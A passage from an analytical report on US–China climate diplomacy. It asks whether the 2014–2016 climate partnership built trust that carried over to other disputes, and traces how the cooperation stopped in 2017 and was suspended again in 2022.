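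Defence officials told CNN (2016) that the White House was discouraging public comment but had issued no official gag order. A senior administration official described this as coordination. Harris and the Pentagon's spokesman denied on the record that anyone had silenced Harris, according to International Business Times' *South China Sea Controversy*. Harris pointed out that he had told Congress and reporters a few weeks earlier that China's militarisation was "problematic". In May the New York Times, in an extract carried by Small Wars Journal (2016), still described his language as starker than Obama's. Someone probably asked commanders to keep quiet for a couple of weeks, and at least some officers took the request as an order.

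The experts interviewed by Navy Times thought the White House wanted Chinese help with nuclear non-proliferation and trade. They did not mention climate, but Obama and Xi issued their third climate statement at the same summit, so Obama presumably wanted that to go well too. Xi did not hold back in return. The Lowy Institute noted that at their meeting he warned Obama not to use freedom of navigation as a cover for infringing China's sovereignty.

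Climate does appear in a second dispute over language that September. Navy Times' *White House tells the Pentagon to quit talking about competition with China* reported that the National Security Council had told Pentagon leaders to stop using the phrase "great power competition". A senior official defended the decision by saying that no slogan could describe so complicated a relationship, and cited the climate pact and global health as examples of progress. This is the clearest documented connection between climate cooperation and softer American language, but it involves only a phrase, and the order did not work very well. Carter answered "Absolutely right" when a senator asked him whether the United States was in great power competition with China.

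### Whether the restraint depended on climate

US conduct before the climate talks suggests that Washington would have been cautious in the South China Sea even without them. When McCain pressed defence officials in 2015, they disclosed that the Navy had not made a freedom of navigation passage against a Chinese-occupied island there for three years. The restraint therefore dates back to about 2012, when climate cooperation had achieved little and there was no joint deal to protect.

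The other comparison is with Trump, who had no interest in protecting a climate agreement. In February and March 2017 the Navy and Pacific Command asked at least three times for permission to make such passages, and the Pentagon refused each time. The Diplomat suggested that the administration wanted to avoid trouble before Trump met Xi in April, and then wanted Chinese help with North Korea. American presidents seem to put off naval passages before summits regardless of what is on the agenda.

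Climate may well have been one of several reasons Washington chose a mild passage in October 2015, but it is much less likely to have been the deciding one. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that Washington gave up the South China Sea to protect the Paris climate conference, because it was publicising China's actions there during the same months. *Naming and Shaming* (Campbell 2015) recounts that a US surveillance plane flew to three of the reefs on 20 May 2015 with a CNN reporter on board, and that the crew received eight radio warnings. Washington also announced a five-year, $425 million programme to help countries in the region watch and patrol their waters (CNAS 2016).

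The harm done by the restraint is also easy to exaggerate. The Pentagon later put the total area of new land at about 3,200 acres, so around nine-tenths of it already existed by June 2015, a month or so after Carter asked for options. An earlier passage could not have prevented that construction. Officials knew that patrols alone would not stop the building, and intended them to protect the right to sail there. The delay did work against that purpose, because five months of public argument turned a passage the Navy had meant to be routine into a major event.

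Critics who agree that Obama was too soft don't all think that climate gave China leverage. The Heritage Foundation's *Climate Change, Taiwan and U.S. Foreign Policy* argues that Beijing would see fewer American naval operations as something it was owed, and would offer no climate cooperation in return. If so, restraint at sea was a poor way to win Chinese cooperation in Paris, though American officials could still have tried it. By contrast, a commentary in The Diplomat (2016) argues that "hawks" and the military had come to dominate Obama's East Asia policy and had made the dispute worse.

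### Missile defence and the Pacific trade pact

The rivalry was also growing well beyond the South China Sea. On 8 July 2016, four days before the arbitration ruling, the United States and South Korea announced that they would deploy THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, to defend against North Korea. China objected strongly, partly because the system's radar could reach into Chinese territory, and later punished South Korean companies. At the time of the announcement, China had signed the Paris Agreement but not yet joined it, which suggests that the White House was not shaping its security policy around climate. China went on to join the agreement despite its objections to THAAD.

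China may have come to need American goodwill less, for reasons largely unrelated to climate or the South China Sea. Arthur Kroeber, who ran a research firm in Beijing, said in the Los Angeles Times article *Obama makes progress on climate change* (2016) that there was "much less of a perception" in China that it needed anything from the United States, which left Washington with less leverage. This explanation of the lost leverage is simpler than the critics', and it would also apply to trade and human rights.

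Washington was meanwhile negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve countries that did not include China. Many people in China thought its purpose was to shut them out. Carter said he would rather have had the pact than another aircraft carrier in the Pacific, because it would have made Asian countries less dependent on Chinese trade. Beijing disliked the pact, but according to Carter it was one of two priorities in Asia for Kerry, the official most often suspected of putting climate first. The twelve countries signed it in February 2016, but the four candidates who won the most votes in that year's American presidential contest all opposed it, and Congress abandoned it after the election.

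## The partnership at its height, 2015–2016, and whether trust rose beyond it

Between September 2015 and October 2016, American and Chinese climate negotiators went beyond announcing their own targets and helped write the Paris Agreement and bring it into force. They then backed separate agreements on refrigerant gases and air travel. The disputes over hacking and the South China Sea continued throughout. If climate cooperation made the two countries trust each other more on other matters, the change should have been easiest to see in these months.

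### The second climate statement

The November 2014 announcement had contained targets but few policies for meeting them. By 25 September 2015 Obama had finished his Clean Power Plan, which would bring power plant emissions 32% below their 2005 level by 2030, a little more than the 30% he had first proposed. Xi promised that China would open a national carbon market in 2017, in which companies that emit more than their allowance have to buy permits from companies that emit less. It would cover power, steel, chemicals, building materials, paper and non-ferrous metals. (Trading actually began in 2021, and only among power companies.)

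China also promised to cut its carbon intensity by 60–65% between 2005 and 2030, according to the text published by the USC US-China Institute. It had already pledged a 40–45% cut by 2020. The new promise was slightly more demanding, since meeting both would require cuts of 4.0–4.4% a year in the 2020s, compared with 3.3–3.9% a year over the previous fifteen years.

China's financial pledge was a bigger change. China promised ¥20 billion for a fund to help other developing countries deal with climate change. IISD (2015), a research institute that follows UN negotiations, valued this at $3.14 billion, slightly more than the $3 billion Obama had pledged to the Green Climate Fund, the main UN fund for the same purpose. By setting up its own fund, China could match the American sum without accepting the duties of a rich country.

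The first statement made the second easier. Both presidents had announced targets, so each wanted the other to show how he would meet his. The joint working group had grown from five projects in 2013 to about ten. In 2015 the two governments also added a regular dialogue on their domestic climate policies, where American officials who doubted that China was serious about its carbon market could ask their Chinese counterparts about it.

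### The bargaining in Paris

The compromise phrase of 2014, "in light of different national circumstances", was probably the most useful thing the negotiators brought to Paris. Because circumstances change, it allowed for a country that was poor in 1992 to take on more duties as it grew richer. In September 2015 the two presidents repeated the phrase and said that differences between countries should appear in "relevant elements" of the agreement. Negotiators could therefore decide topic by topic how much to ask of developing countries, instead of drawing a single line between rich and poor as they had in Kyoto.

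The Paris Agreement follows this approach. Its second article repeats the 2014 phrase almost word for word. All members set targets, rich countries have the main duty to provide money, and developing countries that need it get some flexibility in how they report. The article on reporting also begins with the aim of building "mutual trust and confidence", the words Obama and Xi had used in September. Other governments helped shape all these clauses, but the match is too close to be a coincidence.

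The two sides kept arguing at the Paris conference even though they had agreed on wording in advance. Stern told Georgetown University's podcast that the Americans were still "wrestling" with the Chinese two days before it ended, and that both sides knew they "had to get this done". After two joint statements, a failure in Paris would have embarrassed both presidents, so their negotiators had a reason to settle even where they didn't trust each other.

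The effect on other countries is harder to measure. On the opening day in Paris, Obama said that more than 180 countries had "followed" the 2014 announcement with targets of their own, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Obama and President Xi of China Before Bilateral Meeting* (2015). But governments had agreed in Warsaw, a year before the announcement, that every country would bring a contribution, and many of these countries would therefore have set targets anyway.

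The two countries could take away other countries' excuses for inaction. Developing countries could no longer argue that China, the largest of them, was refusing to set a target for its total emissions, and rich countries could no longer call their own cuts pointless because China was doing nothing. Ewing, an Asia Society researcher, argues in *U.S.-China Climate Relations* that Obama and Xi got past the old quarrel because both preferred a system of voluntary national targets, in which neither would feel tightly bound. That preference would have made a Paris-style agreement attractive to them even if they had trusted each other no more than they did in Copenhagen.

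### Joining on the same day

The agreement could take effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. By the UN's count, China and the United States produced about 38%. Once both had joined, countries producing about 27% of the remaining emissions (17 ÷ 62) also had to join to meet the emissions threshold, compared with about 89% (55 ÷ 62) if both had stayed out.

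This is why their promise in March 2016 to join the agreement that year mattered to everyone else. Perciasepe (2016), then head of an American climate think tank, credited the two countries in *Bob Perciasepe's statement on the US-China joint announcement on the Paris Agreement* with helping the agreement take effect quickly. They joined in Hangzhou on 3 September, the day before a G20 summit there. By 5 October, enough countries had followed for the agreement to take effect on 4 November, less than eleven months after governments adopted it.

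Joining the Paris Agreement together meant that neither country had to go first, so it was not necessarily the sign of trust it is often taken for. A government confident of its partner could have joined in the spring and waited. Both sides also had a reason to hurry. No member could leave until four years after the agreement took effect, so bringing it into force in November 2016, before Obama's term ended in January 2017, would keep the next president in it until November 2020. Obama had good reason to want that, as did Chinese officials who doubted that American climate policy would outlast him.

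### From Paris to refrigerants and aviation

In their joint statements the two presidents also took up problems that governments were negotiating in other bodies. On some of these their promises became more definite each time, as a comparison of the USC US-China Institute's text with the Public Papers of the Presidents and the White House's *Joint Statement—United States-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) shows:

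| Subject | September 2015 | March 2016 | September 2016 | Result by the end of 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFCs, the refrigerant gases | More dialogue, and work through the Montreal Protocol | An amendment to the protocol that year | An early freeze and an early first cut, with more money for developing countries | Kigali Amendment, 15 October |
| International flights | Work through the UN aviation agency | A global market-based scheme | Both "expect to be early participants" | The agency's members approve a scheme, 6 October |
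| China's public money for polluting projects abroad | China will tighten its policies | China has been tightening them | China is taking steps to tighten them | No fixed limit |

The HFC agreement reached in Kigali, Rwanda, is the best example of one climate agreement leading to another. By September 2016 China accepted that developing countries should freeze HFC use early, and it wanted richer countries to pay more of the cost. In Kigali, rich countries agreed to start cutting in 2019, China and most other developing countries agreed to a freeze in 2024, and India and several others agreed to one in 2028. China's support for an early date made it harder for other developing countries to insist on a later one. Without the three years of joint US–China work that began at Sunnylands, the Kigali agreement would probably have come later.

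The partnership contributed less to the aviation scheme, under which airlines buy credits to offset the growth in their emissions. The UN agency was under pressure anyway, because the European Union had threatened to charge foreign airlines for their pollution if the agency did nothing. Keohane (2016), in *U.S. and China joining Paris Agreement demonstrates global momentum*, still counted aviation among the year's three climate priorities on which the two countries had made progress. China did not join the scheme's voluntary phase when it opened in 2021.

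Little changed on overseas finance during a year of successful climate diplomacy. The American government had stopped financing most new coal plants abroad and wanted China to do the same. In all three statements, China offered policies "with a view to strictly controlling" such spending, but it never named a limit or a date. Committing to either would have meant lost business for the Chinese companies building those plants and the Chinese banks lending for them.

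Tariffs on environmental goods are an even better test, because if climate trust was going to help anywhere in trade, it should have helped where the two issues overlapped. The United States, China and other members of the World Trade Organization were negotiating to abolish tariffs on products such as solar panels and wind turbines. When Obama and Xi met on 31 March 2016, they agreed to cooperate more closely in those talks and to take each other's concerns into account, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2016). The talks still collapsed that December.

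### What officials meant by a pillar

The two governments described the partnership in grander terms over the year. They called climate "a new pillar" of the relationship in September 2015, "a pillar" in March 2016 and "a central pillar" in September 2016. In the March statement, which is in the Public Papers of the Presidents, they also called their joint climate efforts "an enduring legacy of the partnership between our two countries".

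Officials rarely explained how climate cooperation was supposed to support the rest of the relationship. Obama mostly treated it as an example of what the two countries could do together. The White House's *Remarks by President Obama Before Bilateral Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2016) records him in Hangzhou calling their joining of the agreement "just one example of what can happen when our two countries work effectively together". At the Paris climate conference the previous November, he had said that the Strategic and Economic Dialogue and exchanges between the two militaries had helped to find more areas for cooperation. He credited progress on cyber and maritime disputes to his and Xi's "candid way of discussing these issues" rather than to their work on climate.

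Before the same meeting, Xi mentioned economic policy, terrorism and then the climate conference as parts of the "new model of major country relations" he wanted. According to the account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Xi Jinping Meets with President Barack Obama of the US* (2015), he credited his September state visit with new progress in the relationship. This is closer to the common-cause explanation.

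Chinese commentators were more hopeful about what cooperation could lead to. Two weeks before the state visit, the researcher Sun Chenghao wrote in China-US Focus that he expected practical cooperation to build "positive energy" in the relationship. A journal of the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) called the climate work a "vivid example" of how cooperation between the two countries could help the world. A later Chinese podcast, Yu's *Positive Breakthroughs*, says many people had wanted climate to become a "new anchor" because trust was eroding in trade, politics and security.

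Climate could serve as an anchor, a more modest hope than spillover, if it gave both governments a reason to keep talking when other subjects were going badly. There is some evidence for this. The White House's *Readout of the President's Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) records that Obama used their meeting at the Paris conference to press Xi again on the cyber agreement. But the two presidents already had plenty of other summits where they could meet.

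### What the two publics thought

Opinion polls can show whether ordinary people noticed a change, but not whether officials trusted each other. Every spring the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in many countries whether they had a favourable opinion of China and of the United States. The American figures below are from Pew's *As Trade Tensions Rise, Fewer Americans See China Favorably* (2018). Pew did not survey China in 2017.

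| Spring | Americans favourable to China | Americans unfavourable to China | Chinese favourable to the US | Climate events since the previous spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40% | 40% | 43% | None of note |
| 2013 | 37% | 52% | 40% | Working group set up |
| 2014 | 35% | 55% | 50% | Sunnylands agreement on HFCs |
| 2015 | 38% | 54% | 44% | Joint targets |
| 2016 | 37% | 55% | 50% | Second and third statements, Paris |
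| 2017 | 44% | 47% | – | Both countries join; Trump elected |

American opinion of China hardly moved while the partnership was at its height. Sampling error alone could produce changes of two or three points. The big fall came between 2012 and 2013, before the partnership, and the only clear improvement came in 2017. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Views of China Improve as Economic Concerns Ease* (2017) linked that improvement to falling worry about jobs, debt and trade, although it might be a delayed response to the climate agreements. The share of Americans who called the trade deficit with China a very serious problem dropped from 61% in 2012 to 44% in 2017.

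Chinese opinion of the United States did not track progress on climate cooperation. It improved by ten points in the year before the Beijing announcement and fell by six in the first survey after it. By 2016 it had returned to its 2014 level.

Americans did not become less worried about China's effect on the environment, the issue on which a climate partnership should have changed their minds first. In 2012, 50% called it a very serious problem. The figure was 49% in spring 2015, a few months after the Beijing announcement, and 53% in 2017, according to Pew Research Center's *Topline Questionnaire* (2017). Confidence in Xi also barely changed. In 2014, 28% of Americans had at least some confidence that he would do the right thing in world affairs, compared with 31% in 2017.

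*Chinese Public Sees More Powerful Role in World* (Wike and Stokes, 2016) reports a survey of 3,154 people in China between 6 April and 8 May 2016, just after the third climate statement and around the day both countries signed the Paris Agreement. Half liked the United States, but 52% thought it was trying to stop China from becoming as powerful, and only 29% thought it accepted China's rise. The share who saw American power as a major threat had risen from 39% in 2013 to 45%, higher than for any other threat in the survey. The answers about American intentions and power are a closer measure of trust than favourable opinion is, because people can like a country's films and universities and still expect its government to harm them.

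The same survey suggests why the climate agreements made so little impression. Only 34% of Chinese respondents called climate change a major threat, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 53% of Americans. An agreement about a problem that most people don't consider a major threat is unlikely to change their view of a foreign power.

The best-timed survey began two days after both countries joined the Paris Agreement. From 5 to 13 September 2016, the polling company Dataway Horizon interviewed 1,520 adults in their homes in fifteen large Chinese cities, including Hangzhou. Its partner, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, had asked 2,061 Americans similar questions in June. Friedhoff and Kafura (2016) report in *Views from the G2* that 61% of the Chinese respondents thought relations with the United States were getting worse and 18% thought they were improving. Among the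 Americans, 40% thought relations were getting worse and 11% thought they were improving. Two-thirds of the Americans believed China was actively working to undermine American influence.

People in both countries still liked the idea of cooperation. About 63% of Americans preferred friendly cooperation with China to limiting its power. On a scale of warmth from 0 to 100, Chinese respondents gave the United States an average of 67, while Americans gave China 44. The survey did not cover rural China and had no earlier round for comparison, so it can't show whether distrust had grown. But most of the urban Chinese respondents thought the relationship was deteriorating, even at the height of the partnership.

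Gallup's polls are slightly more favourable to the partnership. Gallup found that 41% of Americans had a favourable opinion of China in 2012, 44% in early 2016 and 50% in February 2017, the highest figure since the late 1980s. The China Daily columnist Chen (2017), in *Americans' opinion of China on the rise, Gallup survey finds*, welcomed the result but noted that a Pew Research Center survey taken the month before seemed to contradict it. Pew found that 22% of Americans called China an adversary and another 43% called it a serious problem.

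Americans' opinion of China might have worsened without the climate agreements. Their worry about Chinese cyberattacks rose during these years, but their overall opinion of China held steady, so something may have offset that worry. Pew's figures suggest it was the economy, since economic worry fell, but they can't rule out a small contribution from the climate agreements.

### What indices of the relationship can show

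Several researchers have tried to measure the state of the relationship directly. In *U.S.-China Tension*, Rogers, Sun and Sun (2024) search seven American newspapers for articles that mention both countries, a subject the countries dispute, and a phrase that indicates tension. Their index is the share of each month's articles that meet all three conditions. They chose the search terms by running statistical models on a large set of articles they had already identified by hand as being about tension.

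The index moved roughly together with other signs of conflict, such as how often company executives discussed US–China tension with investors, how much of Congress's legislation was anti-China, and how often the two countries disagreed at the United Nations. This suggests that the index reflects more than changes in what newspapers choose to cover.

The peaks they single out came in 1999, when American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, in 2001, in 2008 and from 2018 onwards. *US–China Tensions* (Rogers, Sun and Webster, 2021) used ten newspapers for an earlier version of the measure, which was highest in March 2020, when Trump was blaming China for the coronavirus. None of these peaks fell in 2014–2016, so by this measure the disputes of those years were less severe than the crises before and after. This is consistent with the climate partnership having calmed relations, but there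 were also no such peaks from 2002 to 2007, when there was no partnership.

The index also can't distinguish trust from a lack of open quarrels. Two governments that deeply distrust each other may go months without a dispute that newspapers report. And a report that Obama and Xi had joined the Paris Agreement despite tension over the South China Sea could count towards tension, although its main news was cooperation.

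Other indices score individual events. Pang's *GDELT US-China Bilateral Events Database* contains about 1.8 million reported interactions between the two countries since 1979, each rated from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative). Tsinghua University in Beijing has long scored China's relations with each of the great powers in a similar way, adding up good and bad events to place each month on a scale from −9 to 9. Unlike the newspaper index, these scores count cooperation, including joint climate statements, which raise the score even if nothing else has improved. A test for spillover using such data would therefore have to remove every climate event and check whether the remaining events became friendlier after November 2014.

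### Trust between governments and between negotiators

The evidence for growing trust is strongest among the climate negotiators. Stern and Xie had already learned each other's limits, and their teams were now writing longer and more detailed texts together every few months. Stern recalls that in 2009 the Chinese were asking whether he was "the right guy" and had the authority to speak for his government. By 2015, after two presidential statements, they no longer needed to ask. But their confidence was in him personally, and he left the job in 2016.

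Within climate policy, China became willing to accept terms it had resisted in Copenhagen, above all reporting and review of its emissions under rules for every country. This may show that trust between the two governments grew somewhat. But the partnership's main achievements required each government to do things it already wanted to do, and where one side's action depended on the other's, they arranged to act at the same time.

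In the Chinese account of the meeting on 31 March 2016, the two governments still seem to be asking each other for assurances on issues other than climate. Xi asked the United States to keep its promise not to take sides on who owned the islands in the South China Sea, to give no help to supporters of Tibetan independence, and to loosen its limits on high-tech exports to China. Obama repeated existing American policy on Taiwan and Tibet. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports no new American promise on exports. Greater trust might have made a difference there, because Washington restricts such sales partly for fear that the Chinese military will use the technology.

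Chinese experts who followed the relationship closely saw cooperation and friction growing together. Wu (2015), who directed the centre for American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai, described 2014 this way in *论中美关系的新常态* ("On the new normal in China–US relations"). Wu (2016) reviewed 2015 in *新常态下中美关系发展的特征与趋势* and found that competition and friction were rising, that new cooperation had made the relationship more important, and that the risk of losing control in the South China Sea had increased. This is roughly what one would expect if the two governments were keeping climate separate from other issues, since spreading trust should have eased friction at least somewhere.

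Other specialists were more pessimistic. In *U.S. Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy toward China and China's Response*, Zhang (2016) urged Beijing to strengthen its economy, military and foreign partnerships to withstand American pressure. One would expect suspicion of Washington at Zhang's think tank, which was backed by China's state security ministry, but the paper's date is significant because climate became a "central pillar" that same year. The Asan Forum's *Grading Xi Jinping's America Policy* gave Xi a C-minus and judged that his "new type" of relations with the United States was failing. Yu calls the period a golden era for climate cooperation but also says that mistrust between the two countries was growing.

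Ewing comes closest to claiming the opposite, writing after Trump had taken office that dropping climate from the agenda had removed "a valuable mutual confidence-building measure". Climate cooperation may have built some confidence, but he names no dispute that it made easier to settle and no official outside climate policy who became more willing to rely on the other side.

Stern himself was cautious by 2019. He still thought climate had become the positive pillar he had proposed to Xie ten years earlier, but he also saw "a lot of disillusionment and unhappiness" with China among American specialists of both parties, and thought some of it was legitimate. His case for working with China on climate no longer depended on benefits to the wider relationship. He said the United States had no choice because China produced more than a quarter of the world's emissions.

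## Withdrawal, separation and suspension, 2017–2024

When Stern made that case in 2019, the US government had kept climate out of its high-level talks with Beijing for two years. Climate diplomacy between the two countries stopped and restarted twice between 2017 and 2024. Washington ended it in 2017, and Beijing ended it in 2022 over Taiwan. These breaks make it possible to check whether climate cooperation had supported cooperation on other issues, and what it needed to survive.

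### The American exit of 2017

Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but climate had already disappeared from US talks with China. Ewing observed in April that Trump had taken climate off the agenda "completely". The two governments had stopped discussing the subject rather than returning to their old quarrel about who should cut emissions.

The Trump administration soon also ended the Climate Change Working Group and a ten-year programme of cooperation on energy and the environment that dated from 2008, according to Barnes, Dai and Luh (2020) in *How the US and China Could Renew Cooperation on Climate Change*.

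Lower-level work lasted longer. As Trump arrived in Beijing in November 2017, Wagner and Zou's *What's next for US-China climate cooperation?* counted dozens of technical exchanges, pilot projects and research programmes still running, including the Clean Energy Research Center. The US Environmental Protection Agency had helped convene a meeting in Tianjin on cleaner ports and ships that May, and a forum on energy efficiency had met in Denver in October. Wagner and Zou, who had both worked on climate in or close to government, expected officials to talk more about "energy" and less about "climate", but thought most programmes would continue as long as they had money.

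That was too hopeful. By 2023 the two governments had to agree to restart the same energy efficiency forum and to "recommence" their talks on energy policy. Technical programmes could evidently run for a while without the presidents' support, but not indefinitely. An early sign of this came in the summer of 2017, when the mayor of Boston cancelled a US–China meeting on cities and climate because the federal government was giving it too little support.

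Some American states tried to continue climate cooperation themselves. The day after Trump's announcement, California's governor, Jerry Brown, flew to China for a week. He met Xi, and the California Governor's Office's *Governor Brown Discusses Climate Action with German Federal Minister for the Environment* (2017) lists agreements with China's science ministry and with the leaders of Sichuan and Jiangsu provinces. Brown also joined the governors of New York and Washington State in an alliance of states that still supported the Paris Agreement. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger had already raised climate and energy in Beijing in 2005, according to Feng's *California pushes ahead for new era of US-China climate partnerships*.

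### Whether losing the climate talks did wider damage

In 2018 Washington began putting tariffs on Chinese goods, and Beijing responded with its own. The trade war began about a year after the United States announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement. On timing alone, this fits the idea that trust built through climate cooperation had been helping the two countries on other issues.

It fits the causes of the wider decline less well. Trump campaigned against China's trade surplus before he had the power to stop any climate talks. Barnes and colleagues wanted climate cooperation back, so they had a reason to stress the harm done by its loss. Yet they attribute the wider decline to China's conduct in Hong Kong and Xinjiang, its treatment of foreign companies and their intellectual property, security concerns, the trade war and new American obstacles to joint research. A climate working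 group seems unlikely to have changed China's policy on Hong Kong.

The relationship also didn't collapse when the climate talks did. Trump and Xi visited each other's countries in 2017 and discussed trade and North Korea. Wagner and Zou expected senior Chinese officials not to raise climate at such meetings and to concentrate on stabilising the relationship. If those officials had believed that climate talks stabilised it, they would have had a good reason to insist on them, though they may just have judged that Trump would refuse.

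There is some further evidence in what Beijing was able to cut off in August 2022. It cancelled defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea, and suspended cooperation against drugs and crime. These channels still existed more than five years after climate had left the agenda, so they can't have depended on it very heavily. (Biden's officials may have revived some of them in 2021, and a channel can exist without achieving much.)

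The loss of the climate talks therefore seems mostly to have accompanied the decline in relations rather than caused it. The relationship did lose a source of good news. Wagner and Zou thought the Obama-era talks had been valuable partly because they showed the two countries working together. Without them, politicians in both countries may have found it easier to argue that cooperation was pointless, but that effect would be small and very hard to measure.

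### China's carbon-neutrality goal

On 22 September 2020 Xi told the United Nations that China would aim to become carbon neutral before 2060, which means emitting no more carbon dioxide than it removes from the air. The United States was six weeks from leaving the Paris Agreement. Three days after the speech, the State Department published an 1,800-word fact sheet on China's environmental violations, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China can turn its carbon-neutral pledge*.

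*The secret origins of China's 40-year plan to end carbon emissions* (Bloomberg News, 2020) reconstructs how China reached the decision. Xie Zhenhua, Stern's old counterpart, was by then running a climate institute at Tsinghua University, where scientists had spent more than a year modelling ways to reach net zero. He submitted their proposal as an adviser to the environment ministry, and it probably reached Xi through Han Zheng, a vice premier on the Standing Committee. Most people who usually had a say in Chinese climate policy knew nothing about it. Foreign pressure came from Europe. A few days before the speech, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the head of the European Commission urged Xi by video to set such a goal, but he gave no hint that he was about to.

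American diplomacy has no part in this account. China made its largest climate promise when it had no climate partnership with Washington, which strengthens the suspicion that it would have set some target in 2014 even without one. The earlier cooperation may still have helped indirectly. Xie had spent more than a decade in climate negotiations, and Bloomberg credits him with a talent for presenting what other countries wanted from China as serving the Communist Party's own aims.

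His institute's plan also let the leadership put off the hardest choices. China would change its energy supply gradually until about 2035 and then much faster, with almost seven times as much solar energy and nearly five times as much nuclear power. Two activists who had worked with Xie said that setting the peak earlier than 2030 would probably have caused a backlash among senior officials. Podesta and Stern had run into the same limit in October 2014.

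### Whether climate could stand alone

Biden brought the United States back into the Paris Agreement and made Kerry his climate envoy. On 27 January 2021, a week after the inauguration, a reporter asked Kerry how he would get China to negotiate when relations were so poor. Kerry said that intellectual property theft, market access and the South China Sea were serious disputes, and that they "will never be traded for anything that has to do with climate" (White House, 2021). He called climate a standalone issue because China produced 30% of the world's emissions and the United States about 15%, so the two countries had to "find a way to compartmentalize".

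Kerry was answering American critics who feared that he would make concessions to get a climate deal. According to the Asia Society, he also wanted China to promise more emissions cuts in the 2020s, so that the two countries would not be cooperating just for the sake of it. Biden's platform had been less strict about separation. Barnes and colleagues note that it would have linked trade to climate by making future trade agreements depend on whether the other country had committed to meeting its Paris targets.

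Beijing replied the next day, when a reporter from China's state broadcaster read Kerry's words to the foreign ministry's spokesman, Zhao Lijian. Zhao said that China was ready to cooperate on climate, but that cooperation in particular areas was "unlike flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill" and was closely tied to the relationship as a whole. He added that nobody should expect China's support while interfering in its domestic affairs and undermining its interests (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021*, 2021).

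Wang Yi made the same point when Kerry was in Tianjin that September, using the image of an oasis that would turn to desert. *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that he also told Kerry the ball was in America's court and that Washington should respond to China's "two lists". Chinese diplomats had handed these lists of complaints to the State Department in July. They included demands to lift sanctions and to stop seeking the extradition of Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the telecoms company Huawei. Wang did not say that climate talks would end if Washington ignored the lists, but he would not have needed to mention them if he were only predicting that a bad relationship would spoil the talks.

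*U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out* reports that Kerry told reporters he had answered that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon". According to the Chinese summary, he also said that climate work could "create opportunities for addressing difficulties facing U.S.-China relations". If the summary is accurate, Kerry wanted to keep climate separate from the rest of the relationship but hoped that cooperation on it would help the two countries with other issues. But Beijing wrote the summary and may have preferred this version because in it Kerry concedes that climate and the relationship are connected.

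In a 2021 commentary carried by Zawya, the political scientist Minxin Pei thought that separation would require more of China than of the United States, because Chinese leaders apparently believed that climate gave them leverage over Biden. He expected climate cooperation to be "volatile, modest, and incremental at best", with each new crisis setting it back.

### The Shanghai and Glasgow agreements

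The two governments cooperated on climate for most of 2021, even though their diplomats had quarrelled in public in Alaska that March. According to the Lowy Institute, Xinhua then reported that the two sides had agreed in Alaska to form a climate working group, but the State Department denied it, so Beijing was not always the more reluctant side. In April Kerry became the first senior member of the new administration to visit China, and he and Xie, who had returned as envoy, issued a joint statement in Shanghai. China then formally accepted the Kigali Amendment on HFCs, the most concrete promise in the statement, though the Lowy Institute thought China would probably have done so without Kerry's visit.

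In late October, Brookings' *Rebuilding US-Chinese cooperation on climate change* described the cooperation of the Obama years as "gone". On 10 November, Kerry and Xie surprised the UN climate conference in Glasgow with a joint declaration, in which the two countries agreed to set up a working group for the 2020s.

The Glasgow declaration came when the wider relationship was bad, which is some evidence that climate cooperation doesn't simply follow that relationship. But relations had improved slightly. In late September American prosecutors had settled their case against Meng Wanzhou and let her fly home, which gave Beijing one of the items on its lists. Biden and Xi were also due to hold a video summit five days after the declaration. The UN conference was itself a deadline, and Deborah Seligsohn and Ilaria Mazzocco note for CSIS that the two countries have a history of reaching agreements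 just before such conferences.

It produced little in the following months. In June 2022, Wallace (2022) interviewed Joanna Lewis and Michael Davidson, an energy researcher at the University of California. Lewis said that cooperation between the national governments was far below its level under Obama. Davidson said that the two sides had once been able to compartmentalise their environmental work, "but that appears to have broken down".

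### The suspension of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi landed in Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China, on 2 August 2022. Three days later, the foreign ministry listed eight countermeasures in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022):

- It cancelled a planned talk between the two militaries' regional commanders, the defence policy talks, and meetings under the maritime safety agreement of 1998.
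- It suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and illegal drugs.
- It suspended the climate talks.

China suspended only the cyber talks after the American hacking charges of May 2014, but in 2022 it broke off talks on subjects that mostly had nothing to do with Taiwan. Taiwan matters far more to Beijing than a hacking case, which may be enough to explain the difference. But in 2014 Xi was also about to host a summit, and by 2022 Washington openly wanted climate cooperation more than anything else it discussed with China. It also wanted several of the other items, such as help with drugs and deportations.

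The Chinese government decided to stop the climate talks to punish Washington over disputes elsewhere in the relationship. Climate cooperation did, in a sense, depend on the rest of the relationship, but Wang's oasis metaphor makes its failure sound like a natural process. Nothing suggests that the envoys had become unable to work together.

Their own statements support this. Kerry said that the suspension "doesn't punish the United States — it punishes the world", according to E&E News. In an interview with China Daily, a state newspaper, Xie called his exchanges with Kerry's side smooth and said the two agreements of 2021 were about to enter their implementation phase when Pelosi's visit forced China to stop (Hou, 2022, *US responsible for climate talks halt, envoy says*). He blamed the United States entirely. Xie probably had no choice about that in public, but his friendship with Kerry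 clearly gave him no power to exempt climate from the suspension. He may also have exaggerated what the suspension interrupted, because nine months after Glasgow the new working group had not yet begun its work.

The Biden administration seems to have kept to Kerry's refusal to trade other issues for climate. In 2021, the same year it sought two climate agreements, it imposed sanctions on Chinese solar companies over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. Xie complained that this had damaged the atmosphere for cooperation. If the administration had been making concessions to China to protect the climate talks, the solar industry would have been an obvious place to make them.

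### From Bali to Sunnylands

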